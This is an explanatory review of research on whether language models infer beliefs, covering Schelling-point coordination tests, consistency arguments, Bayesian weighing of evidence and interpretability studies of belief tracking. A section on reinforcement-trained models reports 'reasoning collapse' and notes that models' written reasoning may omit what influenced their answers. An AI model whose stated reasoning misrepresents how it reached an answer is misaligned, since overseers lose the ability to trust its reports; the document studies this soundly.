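The July study tests whether two copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, base it on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on because they stand out. Each copy plays a character with a profession, and both have to pick the same word from a list of four. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows what:

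| What the players know | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It suits both of them |
| The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can only go by her own profession, and the tailor can allow for that |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

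The prompts also tell both players who knows what, without revealing a profession to a player who isn't supposed to know it. Two players who chose at random would both pick the expected word one time in 16.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model among the 14 tested, succeeded almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it had trouble unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models picked the expected word in only about 20% to 30% of games when one player knew, usually because that player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither knew, most failures involved at least one player choosing a word linked to its own profession.

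Rocca and colleagues also found many failed games in which the written reasoning correctly described what both players knew. They see this as a weakness in turning correct inferences into actions. But a player can reason well and still lose because its partner chooses badly, so a failed game doesn't necessarily show that both players had this weakness.

The tailor could also reasonably choose "stitches" instead of "bicycle", after noticing that three of the words relate to sewing or surgery and guessing that the other player is a surgeon. If the surgeon reasoned the same way, they would win the game, but the researchers would not count this as the expected outcome.

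Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead also calls for caution because the model wrote the scenarios and judged the models' written reasoning. Having written the scenarios, it may have found the intended links between words and professions especially clear. Each model played only ten games for each combination of knowledge and prompt. There were no human players, so the results don't show whether people share Gemini's difficulty when neither player knows the other's profession.

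## What inconsistency and consistency show: the two arguments

Verma and colleagues took GPT-4's switching between answers in the conviction test as evidence against theory of mind, and Muchovej and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when GPT-4o's inferences didn't match its predictions. Other researchers take a long run of right answers as evidence that a model has the ability. Both arguments treat consistency as a sign that a model infers beliefs, although people who can infer beliefs sometimes contradict themselves and a program that can't may never do so.

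### The argument from inconsistency

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A system that infers beliefs gives stable answers that fit together.
2. This model's answers waver or contradict one another.
3. Therefore, this model does not infer beliefs.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Researchers have to measure whether a model's answers really conflict, and some apparent conflicts are doubtful. At temperature 2, a model can switch answers even when it strongly prefers one. Someone can also consistently call buying mouldy crisps unreasonable and accept that Mary didn't know about the mould. Other conflicts are hard to dismiss. In FANToM, for example, GPT-4's answers about what the same character knew conflicted roughly a third of the time.

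The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a system that infers beliefs really has to be consistent.

### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction between having an ability (competence) and showing it (performance). For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. They may drop the toys because they can't control their hands well.

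Firestone's main examples come from image recognition. When a picture showed a cat with the skin of an elephant, people called it a cat, but most neural networks called it an elephant, which seemed to show a deep difference between human and machine vision. Researchers then trained networks on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the object, and the networks began to identify objects by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along but hadn't needed to. That goes a little too far, because the new training may have taught them to use shape. The reminders in SimpleToM are better evidence of a hidden ability, since they changed only the prompt.

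A belief story can also contain obstacles unrelated to belief. Hu and colleagues discuss a story about a hard drive that holds only audio files. The story introduces the drive's label, which reads "video files", with the words "Yet, confusingly". A newly hired engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label. She then reads the label. The official answer is that she believes her boss. But words like "yet" and "confusingly" lead a reader to expect confusion. A model could understand what the boss said and still answer "video" because it gave too much weight to these hints.

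If any failure could be blamed on some obstacle, no test would ever count against a model. Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak. Firestone also describes nine image-recognition networks that learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Neither sharper vision nor a different choice of labels could explain this, so he considers the difference a deep one.

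By the same reasoning, a model's wrong answer about Sally is stronger evidence if the tester has removed misleading words, checked that the model remembers the events, and let it reason before answering.

### People who change their answers

Evidence from children seems to show that inferring beliefs doesn't guarantee stable answers. In *Test-retest reliability for false-belief tasks*, Mayes et al. (1996) showed three false-belief stories on video to 23 children, whose average age was about four, and repeated the test two to three weeks later. The children's answers to the false-belief questions had poor retest reliability, meaning that a child's first result was a poor guide to the second. The children generally did better the second time, with many correcting earlier mistakes, but some gave wrong answers to questions they had previously got right.

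Hughes, Adlam and colleagues (2000), in *Good test-retest reliability for standard and advanced false-belief tasks*, suspected that the videos were partly to blame. They used the more usual puppets and storybooks and found good reliability on most tasks. When they combined each child's results from several tasks, the scores from the two sessions correlated very strongly. Both findings make sense if a single answer is a noisy measure of a child's ability and a combined score is a better one. Tests of language models should likewise rely more on results from many stories than on one inconsistent answer.

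But four-year-olds changing their answers doesn't show that a system that infers beliefs will do the same. Children develop the ability to infer beliefs at about that age, so a child who changes her answer may not have it reliably yet. Treating her as an example of a system that infers beliefs assumes what the false-belief task is meant to find out. Children can also learn or forget things in three weeks, whereas a model normally starts each run in the same state.

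Children may also change an answer because of what the question implies about the person asking. Siegal and colleagues raised this problem in 1988. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) studied it by having preschoolers, mostly four and five years old, guess which of two cups contained a sticker. After each child guessed, the experimenter asked, "Is that your final guess?" Of the children asked by an experimenter who had looked inside the cups, 14 of 22 switched, compared with 7 of 22 when the experimenter had not looked. Before the game, these children had watched the experimenter ask another adult the same question, but only after wrong answers. A second experiment omitted this demonstration and found a similar result: 12 of 18 children switched when the experimenter had looked, and 6 of 18 when the experimenter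 had not.

Switching answers after a neutral question can be sensible. Bonawitz and colleagues also examined recorded conversations between mothers and young children. The mothers followed about 5 of 64 right answers with a neutral question of this kind, compared with 7 of 20 wrong ones. A child who thinks her guess has a 50% chance of being right, and who expects the experimenter to behave like these mothers, should lower that chance to 18% after hearing the question.

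This explanation can account for a model changing its answer when a user asks it to reconsider, but not for a model failing the conviction test, because each run of that test is separate and includes no record of earlier ones.

Adults are a better comparison than children because nobody doubts that adults can infer beliefs. They seldom get simple stories wrong. In CogBattery, people answered 98% of the false-belief questions correctly. A critic can therefore reply that a system that infers beliefs should almost always be right about Sally, however well four-year-olds do. But adults do worse on some other material. About one in six of Trott and colleagues' participants named the wrong location after reading a single short passage.

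Some published scores also make adults look more reliable than they are. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) asked 29,259 people to each judge one true-or-false statement about a short story. To compare people with language models, they used the majority answer to each statement as the human answer. If 60% of the answers to each statement had been right, the human score would have been 100%. The human score on statements with five levels of nested mental states was 98.2%, which doesn't show how often individuals were right. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. A tester who expects every individual to match a majority score makes this mistake.

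The evidence therefore supports only the weaker premise that a system that infers beliefs *usually* gives consistent answers. How often it does so depends on the story, and for most of the stories in these tests, nobody has measured how consistent an individual adult is.

### A model that infers only some of the time

The argument from inconsistency also assumes that a model either always infers beliefs or never does. Suppose a model infers the belief on 70% of questions and gets all of those right. On the other 30%, it follows an association that is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 85%.

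If the model switches between the two methods from one question to the next, it will answer all 11 linked questions in a set correctly only 17% of the time. A tester might conclude that it can't infer beliefs, even though most of its answers come from inference. If the model instead uses one method for all the questions about a story, but answers the same share of questions by inference overall, it will get at least 70% of the sets completely right.

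An inconsistency in such a model supports the narrower conclusion that it did not correctly derive both answers from the same belief. To find out how often this happens, the tester needs many stories, sorted by type. A single contradiction can't show whether the model lacks the ability or failed to use it on one question.

### The argument from consistency

The opposite argument has the same form:

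1. A system that only matches patterns will sooner or later give answers that conflict.
2. This model has answered a wide range of questions without a conflict.
3. Therefore, this model infers beliefs.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes an imaginary machine that is a counterexample to the first premise. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place within a set time, such as an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It answers as an intelligent person would, but it only looks things up. In Block's view, the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, and that one system could be intelligent and another not, even if both would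 behave identically in every possible situation.

Block's machine could pass every test based only on answers. Its answers to linked questions would agree because the programmers had made them do so. Its predictions and inferences could even satisfy Bayes' rule, if the programmers had done the calculations. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. But even if he is right, a series of good answers to false-belief questions wouldn't be enough to show that the machine lacks intelligence.

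Nobody could build a machine that answers every possible belief story from a table. If a story has 20 details and each can take ten forms, the table needs 10²⁰ entries, far more than the number of parameters in any language model. A table could cover a small test such as Muchovej and colleagues' fruit experiment, whose 243 configurations would fit on a few pages. To handle stories in general, a model needs something much more compact, such as a way of working out beliefs or a good shortcut.

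A shortcut can produce very consistent answers. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. It might give this answer every time, however the question is worded, and also say that Anne would send a friend to the kitchen to fetch the fork. The shortcut fails only if the story changes so that the fork starts in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen. Consistent answers therefore rule out only the shortcuts that would have produced conflicting answers on that test.

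Trott and colleagues found some evidence that the associations learned by 41 open-weight models don't fully reproduce human judgements. They treated the models' probabilities as a measure of what can be learned from the statistics of language, and used them to predict people's answers. For every model, the prediction improved when the researchers added whether the character had seen the object move. The best model's probabilities accounted for 26% of the variation in human answers from one passage to another. Larger models might match human answers more closely, but their probabilities alone wouldn't show whether they did so by inferring beliefs or by learning better associations.

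Training on the test itself can also make a model consistent. In one version of this, which Hu and colleagues call "training away", developers update a model on the examples it has failed, so that it stops failing them but still works the same way. In Hu and colleagues' multiplication example, this would mean adding the right product to the lookup table after each mistake. Writing new questions only partly solves this problem for commercial models, because developers may use testers' prompts in later training. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that no longer change, preferably ones that anyone can inspect.

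A model can also learn a test's format without seeing its questions, as Flan-T5 may have done with FANToM. It may still learn something about beliefs this way, just as a student who practises on old exam papers may also learn the subject. But such training makes the model more likely to pass even without inferring beliefs, so a pass is weaker evidence that it infers them.

### How much one result should count

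Both arguments can be restated in terms of probability, though neither works as a proof. Suppose a model that infers beliefs still gets 2% of questions wrong, while one that matches patterns gets 10% wrong. If these errors are independent, the inferring model answers all 11 questions in a linked set correctly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the pattern-matching model.

A tester who considers the two explanations equally likely before the test can apply Bayes' rule:

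P(inference | pass) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

P(inference | failure) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22

A pass therefore raises the probability of inference from 50% to 73%, and a failure lowers it to 22%. Neither result settles which explanation is correct.

A pass is strong evidence of inference only if models that rely on pattern matching rarely pass, and a failure is strong evidence against inference only if models that do infer rarely fail. The table compares five checks on both points. The pass rates in the second and third columns are invented, because nobody has measured them. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, assuming that inference and pattern matching are equally likely before the test.

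| Check | Inference passes | Pattern matching passes | Chance of inference after a pass | Chance of inference after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical answers about a well-known story | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| The same answer after a change of names and objects | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| All answers right in a set of linked questions | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| A false-belief story and a clear true-belief version, both right | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
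| Predictions and inferences that satisfy Bayes' rule | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

Pairing a false-belief story with a true-belief version helps most in telling the explanations apart, and repeating the same question helps least. The paired versions look alike but have different right answers. The true-belief version must be clear, for example by stating that Sally watched Anne move the marble. If it is confusing, even a model that infers beliefs will fail more often, so its failures will do less to distinguish the explanations.

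The test that compares predictions with inferences is so demanding that even a model that infers beliefs might fail it. Passing would be impressive, but without human scores for comparison, GPT-4o's failure is weaker evidence than it first appears. Asking a model to reconsider isn't in the table because a model of either kind might change its answer when a user seems to doubt it.

Results from several tests count as separate evidence only if the tests are independent. If a model passes two independent tests with pass rates of 80% and 30%, the probability of inference rises to 88%. But if any shortcut that passes one test would also pass the other, the second pass adds no evidence. Forty stories built on one template may therefore provide much less evidence than forty independent tests would.

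The pattern of a model's errors can reveal more than their number. Suppose the object's original location is the right answer in eight of 16 stories and the wrong answer in the rest. A model that always names the original location will get the other eight wrong. If a model instead made eight errors at random, the chance that all of them would fall in those eight stories would be one in 12,870.

### Ullman, Kosinski, and Hu and colleagues

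Ullman argues that testers should be sceptical from the start and that informative failures should outweigh a good average score. He gives the example of a machine that gets many easy multiplications right but fails on larger numbers. Its average may still be excellent, but the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers.

With error rates of 2% and 10%, each right answer multiplies the odds that the model infers beliefs by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, while each wrong answer divides them by five. It takes about 19 right answers to make up for one wrong one. If a model that infers beliefs got 8% of questions wrong instead of 2%, a wrong answer would divide the odds by only 1.25. Ullman's advice is therefore best suited to stories that are almost impossible to misunderstand, and some of his own altered stories are less clear than that.

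The conclusion also depends on how sceptical the tester is at the start. A tester who gives the inference a 10% chance of being right will raise that only to 23% after the model passes the linked questions. Another who gives the test result the same weight but starts at 50% will end at 73%, so the two can still disagree about the model.

Kosinski gives more weight to behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' summary, his controversial conclusion is that either theory of mind emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tasks don't measure it in people. He has a fair point, because psychologists attribute theory of mind to six-year-olds based on their behaviour, without knowing exactly how their brains produce the answers. A critic who accepts the tasks for children but rejects them for models needs to explain why.

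One reason is that a child hasn't read thousands of false-belief stories, so she is unlikely to pass by following a pattern learned from them, while a language model could easily do so. The same right answer can be good evidence of theory of mind in a child but weak evidence of it in a model, a third possibility that Kosinski's choice leaves out. His true-belief controls partly address this objection.

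Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computations that produce them, and they trace much of the dispute to this distinction. Some researchers make an even stronger claim when they say that a model has theory of mind. They mean that the shared computations use a theory of how mental states cause actions, and that the model runs this theory in reverse to infer mental states from actions.

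Both sides can be right, because most of the favourable evidence supports the claim about answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence is about computations. Hu and colleagues want tests to focus on computations. One of their examples is AGENT, a benchmark in which a system learns from one kind of situation and is then tested on another that follows the same principle. It may learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. A system that has only learned something about bridges will fail when the test shows someone who can go through a hole in a barrier instead of around it.

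Hu and colleagues also point out that the right standard depends on the purpose of the test. If people could be harmed by relying on the model, its developer may reasonably require it to succeed however complicated the situation is. For this purpose, a failure matters even if the model only misunderstood the word "transparent". A scientist who wants to know whether the model can infer beliefs should discount that failure and test the model again with a simpler story.

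## Evidence from inside the models

As with Block's imaginary machine, a model's answers alone don't show how it produced them. Researchers with access to the model's internal states can examine those instead.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each of its layers adjusts. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers what a character believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that this worked in two models with about 7 billion parameters each.

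But *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that a successful probe is only correlational evidence, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers can get causal evidence by changing an internal state and checking whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the model on two stories and copy some of its internal numbers from one run into the other. Suppose they think that certain numbers record where Sally believes the marble is. If they copy those numbers from a story in which she thinks it is in the box into one in which she thinks it is in the basket, the answer should change to "box". If the answer stays the same, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

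### How a model finds Bob's beer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used this method on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Of the 15 models they considered, only these three got more than 80% of the questions right in both versions of their test.

The stories follow templates. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the correct answer is "beer". For the cup, the correct answer is "unknown", or "coffee" if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

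Prakash and colleagues found that the models use what they call lookbacks. A lookback works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half on the coat and the other in the owner's pocket. The model stores two copies of the same reference in different places and later matches them to retrieve whatever is stored beside the first copy. For Bob and the bottle, this happens in four steps:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are all first.
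2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle next to beer's own mark, which ties the three together.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. They match the copies at "beer", so the model retrieves the mark "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. The model uses "first drink" to find the word "beer" in the story. This is the answer lookback.

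The model gives a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" a separate mark. It keeps one copy of the mark with the sentence and passes another to the question. When the two copies match, the model retrieves information about Carla that lets it answer the question about Bob as if he had seen her fill the cup. Prakash and colleagues think this information is Carla's mark, but they could not establish this.

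### Testing the steps

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers copied the numbers at the last token from a second story into the original. In the original story, the question is about Carla's cup, and the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. If the copied numbers contain the word itself, the model should answer "tea". If they contain only the mark "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer". The model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

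In Llama-3-70B, copying at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to work out which drink to name before it retrieves the word.

Each of the other experiments also used 80 pairs of stories:

| What the researchers replaced | Layers with the predicted effect | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers at the characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | Changes to the other drink |
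| Numbers at the two drinks | 33–38 | Changes to the other drink |
| Numbers at the sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 | "Unknown" becomes a drink |
| Numbers at the question and answer | After 31 | "Unknown" becomes a drink |
| Numbers at that sentence and at the question and answer | From 10 onwards | "Unknown" becomes a drink |

The last three rows fit the ticket idea. At layers 24 to 30, replacing both halves worked, but replacing only one had no effect because the halves no longer matched. The other two models gave similar results.

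The marks don't depend on anyone's name or on which drink is in the bottle, and the answer depends on who did what and who could see it. This looks much more like inference about beliefs than association with a familiar story.

However, the test makes the inference easy. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, so the models just had to apply this rule. Each container is filled only once, so Bob is never mistaken about what is in it; he either knows or has no idea. When the question is about his own bottle, remembering what he poured into it is enough. The sentences about who can see whom provide better evidence about beliefs, but the account is least complete there. With three characters instead of two, all three models still managed the stories without such sentences, but none consistently solved the stories with them.

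### One place for the colour, another for whose view it is

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han gave models texts in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completed "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". The order of the two sentences varied, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour.

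Steele and colleagues searched for a small part of the model's internal state that controls the colour in its answer. When they copied this part from a story with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour. They found it using only questions about belief, but it also controlled answers about reality. In three models from different families, its effect on those answers averaged 87% to 95% of its effect on answers about belief. They call it a value slot because it holds a colour without determining whether the colour belongs to a character's belief or to the world.

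A second part, at the end of the question, which the researchers call a router, determines that choice. When the model was about to complete "The cup is" with "red", they copied in the router from another text, in which someone believes that a different object is green. In every case, the answer became "blue", the colour that Anna believes the cup to be. It would have become "green" if the router carried a colour. A separate router for reality had the opposite effect.

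An intervention can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed the routers during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6% to 0% without the belief router, and accuracy on reality questions fell from 100% to 2.2% without the reality router. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

The study also shows why probes alone aren't enough. In one model, a probe at the colour word perfectly classified whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the value slot that controlled the answer at that position didn't separate the two. A researcher with only the probe could easily have misidentified where the model distinguishes belief from reality.

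Because a model doesn't have to infer a belief that the text states, Steele and colleagues also used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Swapping which painter Carol sees changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. The model stores the inferred colour in largely the same slot as a stated one. The researchers think a lookback puts it there, but they haven't located that step.

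### Model size and nested beliefs

On the stories about Carol, three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, either favouring the last colour or answering unreliably. Three 7-billion-parameter models succeeded whichever painter came last. The difference is partly due to prompting, because four worked examples brought one of the smaller models to 87%, regardless of order. But the same examples didn't help it distinguish Anna's belief from reality.

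Models seemed to need further training as well as size to handle nested beliefs. They were given the text "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red" and had to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time, and the version trained to follow instructions was right 94% of the time. But the base version got almost everything right when the prompt led it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it.

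In the instruction-trained model, the part that controls first-order answers also controlled second-order ones, with 90% of its usual effect. This is weak evidence about nesting, because a model could answer correctly by ignoring "Anna thinks" and completing "Ben thinks the cup is". In another test, on the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers separated the two beliefs and found that the nested belief had its own router. They treat both findings as preliminary because each comes from a single model.

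### Right answers without meaningful reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning can mislead, though it is much easier than intervening on the model's internal states. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show why in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They trained Qwen 2.5 models on 3,200 theory-of-mind questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The models had to write their reasoning before the answer, but the reward depended only on the format and on whether the answer was right.

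A second set of models trained on the correct answers without any reasoning. Neither set trained on fourth-order questions, such as "Where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is?" These are the accuracies on 600 of them:

| Parameters | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
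| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7 billion, version for long texts | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

With reinforcement learning, the smaller models answered more accurately but wrote less reasoning, a pattern Lu and colleagues call reasoning collapse. On a related set of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter as its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. In the tomato example, the smallest model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then named the right container.

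The evidence is less clear for the 3-billion-parameter model. Its responses also became shorter, but GPT-4.1's rating of their quality rose from 0.42 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model could still give a right answer for a wrong reason. In one story, Emily moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle after Ava has left. The model correctly answered that Emily expects Ava to look in the basket, but its reasoning included the false statement that nobody had moved the pumpkin.

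The larger models kept writing at length. When GPT-4o-mini received the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning for long texts, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, and it was still 77.3% when the researchers removed the final conclusion. So the reasoning contained useful information, though in the paper's tomato example the answer appears several times before the conclusion.

Even good written reasoning doesn't prove how a model reached its answer. The model might settle on an answer early and then write a justification, or leave out what influenced it, as models did with the planted hints. A tester could intervene on the text too, by changing a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

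A model may be tracking beliefs even if it doesn't write out its reasoning. Prakash and colleagues' models answered without writing out any steps and did the relevant computation in their layers. Lu and colleagues suspect that their small models learned rules suited to the benchmarks, but they didn't check this by examining the models' internals. In the tomato story, a model could answer correctly by finding which of the four named people left first and naming the container the tomato was in at that moment. This rule works for any number of nested beliefs, as long as the people start in the same room and leave one by one without returning. It would explain why training on three levels of nesting was enough for four. The rule still depends on who saw what, so it is somewhere between inferring beliefs and using a shortcut.

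### Reworded stories and closed models

A mechanism found in one kind of story may not operate in another. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their interventions on BigToM, a set of more natural stories that includes false beliefs. Llama-3-70B seemed to go through similar steps at similar layers, but it stored the information in different parts of its internal state. The researchers could not repeat every experiment, and they call this evidence preliminary. Steele and colleagues' router still worked when they replaced "believes" with "reckons" or "is convinced", but they checked this in only one model and kept the rest of the text as simple as before.

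Behavioural results give a reason for caution. When researchers reworded the ToMi stories for *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), the score of a model trained on the original templates fell by 54 percentage points. Scores for Lu and colleagues' models also fell, but by less. After reinforcement learning, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 93.4% on one benchmark's bare stories and 78.1% when the same events appeared in a fuller narrative. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 67.4% and 62.5%.

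Prakash and colleagues also analysed only questions that the models had answered correctly, so their results don't show what goes wrong when a model fails. Outside researchers can intervene only on open-weight models, so Steele and colleagues could test GPT-4o's answers but not whether it has a router.

### The missing link to consistency and confidence

A limited search found no study that measures a model's internal representation of a belief together with its consistency or confidence on the same questions. Some work comes close:

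- Van Duijn and colleagues describe evidence that internal representations of other people's beliefs shift after changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter.
- *Mechanist* (2026), a study carried out by an AI system, reports two separate groups of components that handle beliefs. Adjusting them corrected some wrong answers and spoiled at most 1.4% of right ones. This links internal states to accuracy, but not to agreement between answers.
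- *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes gave better confidence estimates than the models' own statements did, but apparently not on belief questions.

Steele and colleagues' method could help fill this gap. When a model answers correctly about Anna's belief in one wording but gives the cup's real colour in another, a researcher could copy the router from the first run into the second. If this corrects the answer, the model had stored Anna's belief in both runs, and the inconsistency came from selecting the wrong colour. If it doesn't, the model may not have stored her belief in the second run, or may have stored it in a form that the first router can't select.

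Testing confidence would require stories with partial evidence, such as the one with Sally in the doorway. In *Beliefs in feedback*, mixing two belief states inside a transformer produced predictions between those of the two states. If a language model represents Sally's belief in a similar way, mixing in more of the state from a story where she clearly saw Anne move the marble should gradually raise the probability of "box". The researcher could then prompt the model to rate its confidence and check whether the rating changes too.
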